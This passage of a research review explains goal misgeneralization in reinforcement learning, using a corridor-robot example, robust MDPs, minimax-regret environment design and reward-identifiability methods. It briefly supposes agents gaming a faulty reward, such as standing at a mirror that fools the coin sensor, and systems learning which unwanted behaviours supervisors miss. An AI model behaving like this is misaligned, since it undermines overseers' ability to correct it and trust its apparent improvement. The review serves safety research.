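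In the corridor example, suppose the engineers stored $R_{\text{wall}}$ in the robot's planner, and the new building has two routes to the right-hand wall. The direct route runs along a narrow ledge, where the robot falls with probability $p$. It earns nothing if it falls and, for simplicity, 1 if it crosses. The engineers estimate $p$ at 0.05, but with $\rho = 0.25$ they allow for any value from 0 to 0.3. The long route never fails, but the delay discounts its reward to 0.85. The coin lies to the left across safe floor, as far from the start as the wall is, so fetching it would also earn 1 under $R_{\text{coin}}$.

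| Plan | Return under $R_{\text{wall}}$ if $p = 0.05$ | Worst return under $R_{\text{wall}}$ | Return under $R_{\text{coin}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge to the wall | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Long route to the wall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Walk left to the coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary planner compares 0.95 with 0.85 and takes the ledge, while a robust planner compares 0.70 with 0.85 and takes the long route. The robust planner's guarantee holds, since the robot earns at least 0.85 under $R_{\text{wall}}$. But both planners send the robot to the wall instead of the coin.

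A larger uncertainty set would not change the robot's destination. If $p$ could be as high as 1, the ledge would have a worst-case score of 0 and the robot would still take the long route. If the long route were dangerous too, walking left would still score 0 under $R_{\text{wall}}$, so it could not beat a route with some guaranteed chance of reaching the wall. The adversary can make the wall harder to reach, but it can't add any reward for the coin. At most, it can reduce every plan's worst-case score to 0, which gives the planner no reason to prefer the coin. Caution about unfamiliar states can still sometimes limit the harm from a wrong reward.

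Robustness might also help by luck. If the coin happened to lie on the long route, the robust robot would pick it up and the ordinary one would miss it, but if it lay on the ledge, the ordinary robot would be more likely to get it. The planner's calculation has no term for the coin, so there is no general reason to expect robustness to help.

The guarantee carries over when the stored reward is nearly right. If it differs from the intended reward by at most $\varepsilon$ on every step, the two returns differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the intended return is at least the robust value minus that amount. For the corridor, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this lower bound is $0.85 - 10 = -9.15$, which is too low to be useful. The reward error must also stay within $\varepsilon$ in situations that never came up in training, where designers are least likely to have checked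 the reward.

### How better predictions can make things worse

A better transition model would probably make a planner more competent in new situations, including at pursuing the wrong goal if its reward model is biased. Ngo and colleagues therefore conclude that methods which usually improve generalization may be useless or even harmful when the goal is wrong.

The ledge example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true value of $p$ is 0.3 and the robot breaks a fragile machine by the wall whenever it arrives there. The ordinary planner, which estimates $p$ at 0.05, takes the ledge and breaks the machine in 70% of trials. The robust planner takes the long route and breaks it every time, as would a planner given the true value of $p$.

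This argument depends on how much damage each kind of failure does. If a fall destroys a robot worth more than the machine, the robust planner does less damage overall, despite reaching the wrong place more often. Better predictions can also help when the proxy and the intended goal largely agree, since a delivery robot that stays upright is useful for most deliveries. Ngo and colleagues say only that improving the transition model *could* increase goal misgeneralization, and they support this with reasoning about a hypothetical planner. The effect is most worrying when doing well on the proxy is harmful and the agent's clumsiness had been preventing that harm.

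### Which errors show up after deployment?

Once the robot is in use, errors about dynamics seem easier to catch than errors about the goal, because they lead to failed predictions. If the robot predicts that it will reach cell 6 but observes that it is still in cell 5, it has evidence against its model.

Robust planning can use this evidence. One of Iyengar's methods builds the uncertainty set from recorded transitions. The set includes every distribution whose relative entropy (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the observed frequencies is below a threshold, which is inversely proportional to the number of observations.

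Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence about the ledge. After 20 crossings with one fall, the method allows values of $p$ up to about 0.17, although the large-sample approximation it uses is rough for so few crossings. After 200 crossings with ten falls, the limit is about 0.08. The worst score for the ledge rises from 0.83 to 0.92, and the robust planner switches from the long route to the ledge. The extra data narrows the range of plausible fall probabilities but doesn't correct the goal, so the planner now reaches the wrong place sooner.

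The stored reward $R_{\text{wall}}$ gets no such correction. The robot predicts that it will reach the wall and that its reward function will then return 1, and it is right about both. A log of its predictions and results would show no errors, even though the robot never reached the coin at the other end of the building.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some errors about dynamics stay hidden because the agent never tests them. A robust robot that always takes the long route collects no data about the ledge, so it may keep avoiding the ledge even if it is safe. A policy trained without a model may make no explicit predictions about the next state, in which case its mistakes about dynamics show up only when the robot falls or gets stuck.

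Errors about goals leave evidence if something still measures the intended reward. For example, a sensor that detects when the robot picks up a coin would record nothing at the wall, and an engineer could compare this with the reward the critic predicted. But the evidence helps only if it changes the agent's behavior. The agent in Shah and colleagues' anti-expert experiment could observe its penalties and still followed the wrong partner.

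A robot can test a prediction about the next state by acting and observing what happens, but testing its goal requires somebody to know what the robot should have achieved and measure it correctly. Ngo and colleagues expect this to become harder as systems grow more capable. If supervisors penalize the bad behaviour they notice, a system may learn which unwanted behaviours they miss, and the supervisors may be unable to tell this from real improvement. The evidence about the system's goal could then become less reliable while its predictions about the world improve.

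### Robust training when the reward is right

So far the planner has had the wrong reward. Now suppose the engineers correctly reward the robot for taking the coin, and the robot learns a policy by trial and error. They want the policy to work with floors and motors that differ from those in the simulator.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes two common approaches to uncertain dynamics. In adversarial training, the agent learns to resist a second program that disturbs its states, actions or dynamics to lower its return. In domain randomization, the agent trains in a simulator that draws physical properties from a wide range. According to Kim and Sreenath, adversarial training is often unstable, while domain randomization often produces inefficient or overcautious policies. Their method trains on a range of simulated physics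 and gives extra weight to the versions in which the current policy does badly, within a limit on how far the weights may move.

Suppose the engineers vary the grip of the wheels and push the robot about, but always leave the coin in cell 9. Then $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{\text{wall}}$ give the same reward on every step, however the wheels behave. For every policy $\pi$ and every version of the dynamics $P$ used in training,

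$$V^{\pi}_{P,\,\text{coin}} = V^{\pi}_{P,\,\text{wall}}$$

The two rewards therefore give every policy the same average return and the same worst-case return, and a training algorithm would make the same adjustments under either. Training with slippery floors and sudden pushes teaches the robot to reach cell 9 reliably, but does not discourage it from pursuing the proxy.

This result holds only if no version of the dynamics moves the coin. If a gust of wind could roll it to another cell during a trial, a robot that went to the wall would sometimes miss it and lose reward. An adversary that chooses whole environments, as in the training Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose, can also place the coin somewhere else.

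The CoinRun agents trained by Langosco and colleagues learned the wrong goal even though their training levels varied. This provides some support for the claim that robustness to uncertain dynamics leaves a wrong goal in place, but only indirectly, because the levels varied in layout rather than in friction or outside forces.

The equation shows that the training objective can't favour a coin-seeker over an equally reliable wall-seeker, but robust training could still affect the goal, because disturbances may change which of the two a network learns more easily. A robot that keeps getting knocked off course might do better by steering towards a landmark it can see, which could be either the coin or the wall, than by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

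### Robustness to misleading correlations

Ding, Shi and colleagues studied a closely related failure in *Seeing is not Believing* (2023). A self-driving car might train on roads that are busy by day and quiet at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other, but both depend on things the car doesn't observe, such as the sun and people's routines. The car may learn to rely on the correlation and then fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

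Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary robust MDPs handle this change badly. The uncertainty sets in these MDPs usually allow small deviations of every kind around the training dynamics, but a busy night is a large change of one kind. A small set leaves it out, and a set large enough to include it also includes many impossible situations, which makes the policy too cautious.

Their alternative puts the uncertainty in the hidden cause, $c$. At each step, $c$ comes from a distribution $P^c$ and helps determine the next state. The reward does not depend on $c$ directly. The adversary can change $P^c$, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return.

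They prove that this can make a large difference. Suppose a trial has $T$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the adversary can move more than half of the probability in $P^c$. Then there are problems in which their robust policy beats the ordinary robust policy by at least $T/8$ in the worst case over $P^c$. The gap remains for any size of uncertainty set the ordinary planner uses. The proof constructs problems with this property, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

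Ding and colleagues also trained agents on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks while a misleading correlation held, then broke the correlation and tested them. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the return a standard, non-robust agent earned under training conditions. After the correlation was broken, the standard agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, depending on the task.

Two robust agents, trained with random noise added to their states, each scored lower than the standard agent on six of the eight tasks. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation in the results, but on a driving task called Crossing, the standard agent scored 0.81 and the robust agents 0.47 and 0.60. The same kind of training did help against the disturbance it was meant for. When the researchers added slight random noise to a task in which a robot arm lifts an object, a robust agent scored 0.96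 and the standard agent 0.77.

The new method outperformed all the alternatives on every task after the correlation broke, with scores from 0.61 to 1.04. It takes a recorded state and replaces one feature with the value from another record that differs a lot in that feature but little in the others. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward for the new combination, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. For example, a car with data from only busy days and quiet nights can also practise on a busy night.

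The method would not help the robot in the original training corridors. The coin is in cell 9 in every record, so there is no other coin position to swap in. Even if an engineer inserted one by hand, the learned model would have to predict the reward for standing at the wall without the coin, and both 0 and 1 are consistent with the training data. The method can recombine features that vary in the data, but it can't determine what the reward depends on when the data are consistent with more than one answer.

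These results also don't show how robustness to dynamics affects goals. Ding and colleagues report returns, and a low return could come from a car that drives badly or from one that competently does the wrong thing. In addition, the robust agents they compared trained with noisy states, which is only one way to approximate a robust MDP.

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies robustness to dynamics and measures goal misgeneralization directly. CoinRun would be a convenient environment for one. Researchers could train several groups of agents, each with more variation in gravity and friction than the last, always leaving the coin at the end of the level. They could then move the coin, change the physics, and count capability failures and goal failures separately, as Langosco and colleagues did. If the equal returns in the corridor are a good guide, the more robust agents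 would survive more often but be no more likely to pursue the coin. They might even run past it more often, because more of them would get that far.

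## Does training on worst-case environments correct the goal when the reward is right?

Training on slippery floors can't make the corridor robot prefer the coin, because the coin stays in cell 9 however the wheels behave. An adversary that designs whole corridors can move the coin. If it does, and the reward is correct, a robot that heads for the wall earns nothing, so training can change its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied when such an adversary prevents goal misgeneralization, and found that the result depends heavily on whether the adversary looks for low returns or high regret.

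The uncertainty set contains levels, each of which fixes where a trial starts and how the world responds to actions. The reward function is the same in every level, so the agent is formally pessimistic about its environment but not about its goal. The method can still affect the agent's goal, because coin-seekers and wall-seekers get different scores under the correct reward in some levels.

Under the intended reward $R$, a policy $\pi$ has average return $V^{R}_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ in training and $V^{R}_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$ in deployment. The margin that makes a level distinguishing is $C$. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for $R$.

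The definition treats the two goals differently because training in a level can discourage the proxy only if pursuing the proxy there can lose reward. It doesn't matter how well a coin-seeker would do at reaching walls. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ is the larger share in deployment.

### Why a rare exception is cheap to ignore

Training rarely finds the exact best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by assuming that ordinary training may return any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Their first theorem covers rewards scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of the policies that training may return is optimal for the proxy throughout deployment and also satisfies

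$$V^{R}_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon, \qquad V^{R}_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so the policy's average training loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

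Suppose the engineers put the coin in cell 1 in 1% of the training corridors and leave it in cell 9 in the rest. Without discounting, a coin-seeker averages a reward of 1 and a wall-seeker averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce the wall-seeker, which scores 0 in a building where the coin always lies in cell 1. The wall-seeker's regret in each corridor of that kind is 1, a hundred times its average regret in training.

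The theorem shows what can happen, but it doesn't account for a network's tendency to learn some goals more readily than others. It also depends on training being approximate. If 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, pursuing the wrong one loses 0.01 of average reward, so a perfect optimiser would fetch the coin.

### What minimax regret guarantees

In minimax regret training, the adversary chooses the distribution over levels that gives the current policy the highest regret, and the agent tries to make that regret as small as possible. Suppose training returns a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem then bounds its loss on the intended goal for every distribution $\Lambda$ over the same levels, including whatever distribution it meets in deployment:

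$$V^{R}_{\Lambda}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}_{\Lambda}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

The policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy could behave optimally in all of them, and the smallest achievable regret is 0. The trained policy therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and also on average over any mixture of levels.

This argument doesn't depend on the proxy, so the engineers don't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. If the adversary is imperfect but comes within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible distribution is an approximate minimax regret policy.

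The two theorems use the same symbol for different demands on training. A shortfall of 0.01 in average return is compatible with total failure in one level out of a hundred, whereas a maximum regret of 0.01 means the agent does badly in no level. The second theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal cannot come close to meeting the maximum-regret objective, though one could object that it nearly assumes this conclusion. Experiments are needed to determine whether real algorithms come close to meeting that objective.

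The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the coin in some levels is behind one of two identical doors, and the trial ends when the robot opens either. Its best plan is to choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each version. Because the adversary can always force this regret, reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels doesn't improve the robot's worst case. The robot could ignore a plainly visible coin half the time in every other corridor and still have a minimax regret policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem: once the agent reaches its bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement similar to the one Beukman and colleagues proposed, so that training would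 continue to reduce regret in the other levels.

### Why the lowest score is the wrong target

An adversary could instead look for the levels in which the agent earns least, which corresponds to maximin. This could expose a wall-seeker, which earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere. But the adversary may also choose levels in which nobody can earn anything, which cause the same problem as the patients whom neither treatment helps. The table, again without discounting, adds a corridor where a barrier seals off the coin. Each cell gives the return followed by the regret.

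| Corridor | Coin-seeker | Wall-seeker | Robot that stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Coin in cell 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Coin sealed off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Lowest return, largest regret** | **0, 0** | **0, 1** | **0, 1** |

All three robots have a lowest return of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. An adversary that minimises return can keep choosing the sealed corridor, where every behaviour earns the same return and the robot learns nothing. Every robot has 0 regret in that corridor, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses the corridor with the coin in cell 1 instead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes the general point that regret is low both in levels the agent finds easy and in levels no agent can solve, and highest in levels that are hard but solvable.

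Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a broader result that holds even if every level is solvable. Let $v$ be the best return any policy can earn in the adversary's chosen level. Then some maximin policy earns, in each other level, only the lowest attainable return that is at least $v$. For example, if the hardest corridor is so long that discounting reduces its coin to 0.3, a maximin robot has no incentive to earn more than 0.3 in a short corridor.

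### How the adversary finds its levels

No program can search every maze for the one with the highest regret, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Researchers call these methods unsupervised environment design. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces them to PAIRED, a 2020 method in which one program builds environments for two agents. PAIRED estimates regret by the gap between the agents' scores.

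Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- **Domain randomization** has no adversary. In each round a generator draws a new batch of levels from a fixed distribution, the agent plays them, and the algorithm trains it on the results.
- **Prioritized level replay**, or PLR, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds the agent plays newly generated levels without learning from them, and the program stores those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds the agent trains on stored levels and the program updates their estimates. The version in these experiments ran about two scouting rounds for every training round.
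- **ACCEL** adds a third step to this. After each training round, it makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just played, with twelve small random changes such as adding a wall or moving the starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret on the copies and stores the highest. A rare but useful level can multiply in this way, whereas PLR can only replay it.

Both PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of regret, which requires estimating the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried two methods. The practical one takes the highest return the agent has earned in that level and subtracts its current average. The other, an "oracle", calculates the true best return with a route-finding algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

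### Three mazes

Each of the three test environments is a maze of 13 by 13 cells in which a mouse earns rewards. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to go to that corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and reaching either one ends the trial. The researchers encoded the dish's position in six channels of the mouse's input and the cheese's position in one, to make agents more likely to learn the dish as a proxy. Keys and Chests reworks the game in which agents learned to hoard keys. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

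They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. Domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%, so the 2% that largely fixed CoinRun would not have been enough in either environment. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The failing agents had kept their skills, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones.

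In most cases, regret-based training needed fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization to learn the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned it when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some learned it at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle learned it in all three environments at every share above zero. At a share of one in 100,000, domain randomization would generate only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire training run on either cheese maze, assuming one new level per parallel simulation in each round. ACCEL can turn so few into a large part of its store of training levels.

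In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Giving domain randomization extra steps makes the comparison fairer, because the regret-based methods also have the agent play levels it doesn't train on and took about twice as long to run.

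The thresholds are weak evidence about other environments. When the researchers gave the dish one input channel instead of six, every method was somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding channels made domain randomization much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods. So the 1% figure for this maze partly reflects a bias that the researchers built in. Some agents trained with regret-based methods also still failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tried 122 of them in a single maze.

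The maximin adversary performed as badly as expected from the theory. The researchers modified PLR and ACCEL to store the levels with the lowest returns. In Cheese in the Corner, levels with unreachable cheese came to make up around 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect the main cause was a lack of any reward to learn from, since an agent also learns nothing from a solvable level if it never happens to reach the cheese.

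### When the estimate of regret fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. With only three chests, a mouse seldom earns a high return by chance, so the estimate understated how well a better agent could do. The distinguishing levels therefore seemed to have little regret, and this error hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL is more flexible. ACCEL succeeded when it used the oracle estimate instead.

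In the corridor, this failure can be complete. A robot that has always gone right has never earned anything in a corridor with the coin in cell 1. Its highest return so far and its current average are both 0, so the practical estimate of regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. The method can detect the problem only after the robot has reached the coin at least once, perhaps through random exploration early in training. A habit the robot always follows could therefore be harder to detect than one it usually follows.

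Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) abandons regret because computing it exactly requires the optimal policy, which nobody has for a complex environment. It instead favours levels with high "learnability", meaning levels that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. This may teach skills well, but it has the same problem just described. An agent that always seeks the wall never solves the corridor with the coin in cell 1, so that corridor has no learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and think it could help to the extent that it puts agents in distinguishing levels.

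### Who supplies the distinguishing levels?

The guarantee covers only the levels available to the adversary. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed whether a level was distinguishing, and every method failed when none of the training levels were. The researchers then tried a version in which the last edit moved the cheese to a random cell or, in Keys and Chests, made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the original training levels contained none, and it could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

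This success at 0% depends on someone having designed the editor with an edit that moves the cheese, which is an obvious thing to vary in a maze with three kinds of object. The engineers need a space of levels in which the cheese can be somewhere else, even if they don't know that "go to the corner" is the proxy. An engineer who had thought of this could also have scattered the cheese in the original training levels. The adversary is more valuable when there are thousands of features to vary and nobody knows which few combinations matter.

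For robots, such a space may come from a simulator, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention learned models that generate environments. They expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries that can find or construct rare situations people would miss. If so, the method could improve along with the systems that need it. That is a reasonable hope, but a more capable agent may also encounter situations in deployment that are harder to simulate, and the theorem does not cover situations outside the set. If no distinguishing situation is available before deployment, the agent may have to ask for help.

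Developers of language-model agents already generate training environments automatically, though usually to teach skills. In *GRADUS*, Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a common practice, in which a model proposes tasks and developers keep only those it solves immediately, biases training towards easier behaviour. This filter would also discard tasks that a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, which a regret-maximising adversary would keep. Their alternative works out an environment's rules, such as an airline's refund and cancellation policies, and creates tasks that exercise those rules alone and in combination. With Claude Opus 4.5 proposing the tasks, it raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 59% to 89% on $\tau^2$-Bench, a test of agents that use tools. This suggests that systematic coverage is feasible in environments with explicit rules, but a score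 for task success doesn't show what goal the model learned.

A search found no independent replication of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments and no test of their method on a large language model's goals. In a maze study, Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change what an agent ended up valuing when its two targets shared a feature. A regret-maximising adversary also changes the order in which an agent meets levels, so two agents that behave well in every training level might still have learned different goals. This gives some reason to check how regret-based training affects goals outside the training levels.

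### Which failures count as large?

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, so it doesn't distinguish missed benefits from harm. In one corridor, the robot might leave behind a coin worth 1. In another, with no coin, it might break a vase and earn −1 when it could have earned 0 by standing still. Its regret is 1 in both, so the adversary ranks the two corridors equally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises this objection to theoretical work on AI safety generally and lists Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who measure performance by regret.

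They propose two other reference points. The first is the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent, and any performance below it is harmful. The second, which they call orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as an arbitrary rearrangement of the world. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first towards the second. On this scale, the breakage would be harmful but hardly catastrophic, and the forgotten coin would not be harmful.

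The objection matters little if training brings the largest regret close to zero, since that rules out both kinds of loss. It does matter for current methods, which leave substantial regret on some levels. On those levels, a safety engineer would want to know whether the agent is merely failing to help.

### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward for the intended goal is reliable in distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Minimax regret makes an agent follow the reward function more faithfully in rare situations, which can do damage if the function is wrong there. Suppose the engineers stored $R_{\text{wall}}$ by mistake. In a corridor with the coin in cell 1, a coin-seeker then has regret 1 and a wall-seeker has none. If the robot went for the coin, the adversary would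 select these corridors, and training would eliminate the behaviour the engineers wanted.

Searching for high regret can also favor environments where the reward is wrong. For example, the robot's coin sensor might also fire in front of a mirror, giving a reward at every step the robot stands there. Mirrors might be too rare to matter in ordinary training. But standing at a mirror can give far more reward than any coin, so a robot that ignored the mirror would have very high regret. An adversary with a good estimate of regret would fill its store with corridors that have mirrors, and the robot would learn to stand in front of the mirrors.

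Generating environments automatically makes it harder to check that the reward is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Agent World Model, a system that uses language models to write both an environment and the criteria for success in it. If the criteria are wrong in an unusual environment, there may be no human judgement to check them against. Human feedback isn't always a reliable substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

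Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as underspecified in rare distinguishing levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. An agent trained this way would need a set of candidate rewards for those levels instead of a single trusted one, and could then apply minimax regret to the rewards as well.

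## How can an agent infer a range of possible rewards instead of trusting one?

Engineers could list candidate rewards by hand, or the agent could infer them from evidence about what people want, such as recordings of a person doing the task, judgements about which of two attempts was better, or the reward function the engineers wrote. Researchers call inference from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the evidence, then use it for planning as if it were the true one.

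### Why evidence leaves the reward open

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, does not change which policies are best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They also include the constant reward in this category, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal under it.

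Experimental unidentifiability is more dangerous because two rewards can both explain the behaviour observed so far and still make different behaviour optimal elsewhere. For example, a person who wants the coin ($R_{\text{coin}}$) and a person who wants to reach the wall ($R_{\text{wall}}$) would produce the same recordings in the training corridors. But neither reward is a rescaled version of the other, and one recording with the coin in cell 1 would distinguish them.

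Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments in which a person acts. If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, very few environments are enough to infer the person's rewards. The early ones pair up the states and let the person stay in a state or switch to its partner, and the choice shows which has the higher reward. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In later environments, the person chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). By a rough count, fewer than 30 environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.01.

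Real experimenters have much less control, but watching a person in only one environment can leave large errors in the inferred rewards. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one cell was worth 10 and five cells were worth 1. When they inferred these rewards from a single maze, even the best of many attempts had a worst error that averaged above 5.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what various kinds of evidence leave open even when the data are unlimited. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for whatever the engineers want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The evidence is sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

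$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Most kinds of evidence that Skalse and colleagues study pass this test when the aim is an optimal policy for the same environment. In the training corridors, for example, either reward works. But they conclude that no guarantee is possible if the new environment contains very different states, and that the learned reward will then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

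A change in dynamics can cause the same problem without any new states. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten during training. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for slipping has an expected value of 0.9 per attempt, but so does a reward of 0 for moving and 9 for slipping. Evidence that depends only on expected rewards can't distinguish the two. On a floor where the wheels slip half the time, the expected values become 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, this kind of evidence places no constraint on an action's expected reward wherever the dynamics have changed.

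### The designer's reward as evidence

Engineers often write a reward function and check that it works in a few environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) has the robot treat this function as a clue to what the designer wants. In one example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer penalises grass but forgets that lava exists, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava. A more careful robot would notice that there was no lava in training, so a reward that also penalised lava would have worked just as well there.

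Each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights $w$. The route's total reward is $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes a robot would take there if it planned with $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. If the true weights are $w^*$, then

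$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule turns the assumption into a probability for each candidate $w$, starting from a prior $P(w)$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written.

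Suppose the training map has a dirt path and a shortcut over grass. The designer could have written one of two rewards, one for each route, and she wrote the one that sends the robot along the path. The table compares three candidates for what she wants, with equal prior probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate | Value of path minus value of shortcut | Chance she would write this reward | Posterior probability |
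|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad, lava is harmless | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass is bad, lava is terrible | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass and lava are both harmless | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The designer's choice is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, but it provides no evidence about lava. No training route crosses lava, so lava's weight is always multiplied by zero. The posterior over the weight of any feature that never occurs in training therefore stays as wide as the prior.

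Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. In the training corridors, the robot takes the coin exactly when it reaches the wall, so the evidence constrains only the sum of the two weights. A weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the wall fits as well as the reverse.

The quantity $\tilde Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other has the robot plan with $\tilde w$ in the training environment, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated the resulting behavior $\beta$ times.

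### Planning around unfamiliar terrain

Maximising the average reward would waste this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average weights. The robot instead draws a sample of weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ from the posterior and chooses a route by maximin:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

A more cautious version, which takes the worst weights separately at each step, worked better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because it needs only one sampled reward that penalises lava, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. The scores also need a reference point, because adding a constant to all the features can change which route scores highest. Measuring scores relative to the average behaviour in training worked best.

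The main experiment used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and lava replaced 5% of the terrain in the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it entered lava far less often using inverse reward design with cautious planning than when it took the designer's reward literally.

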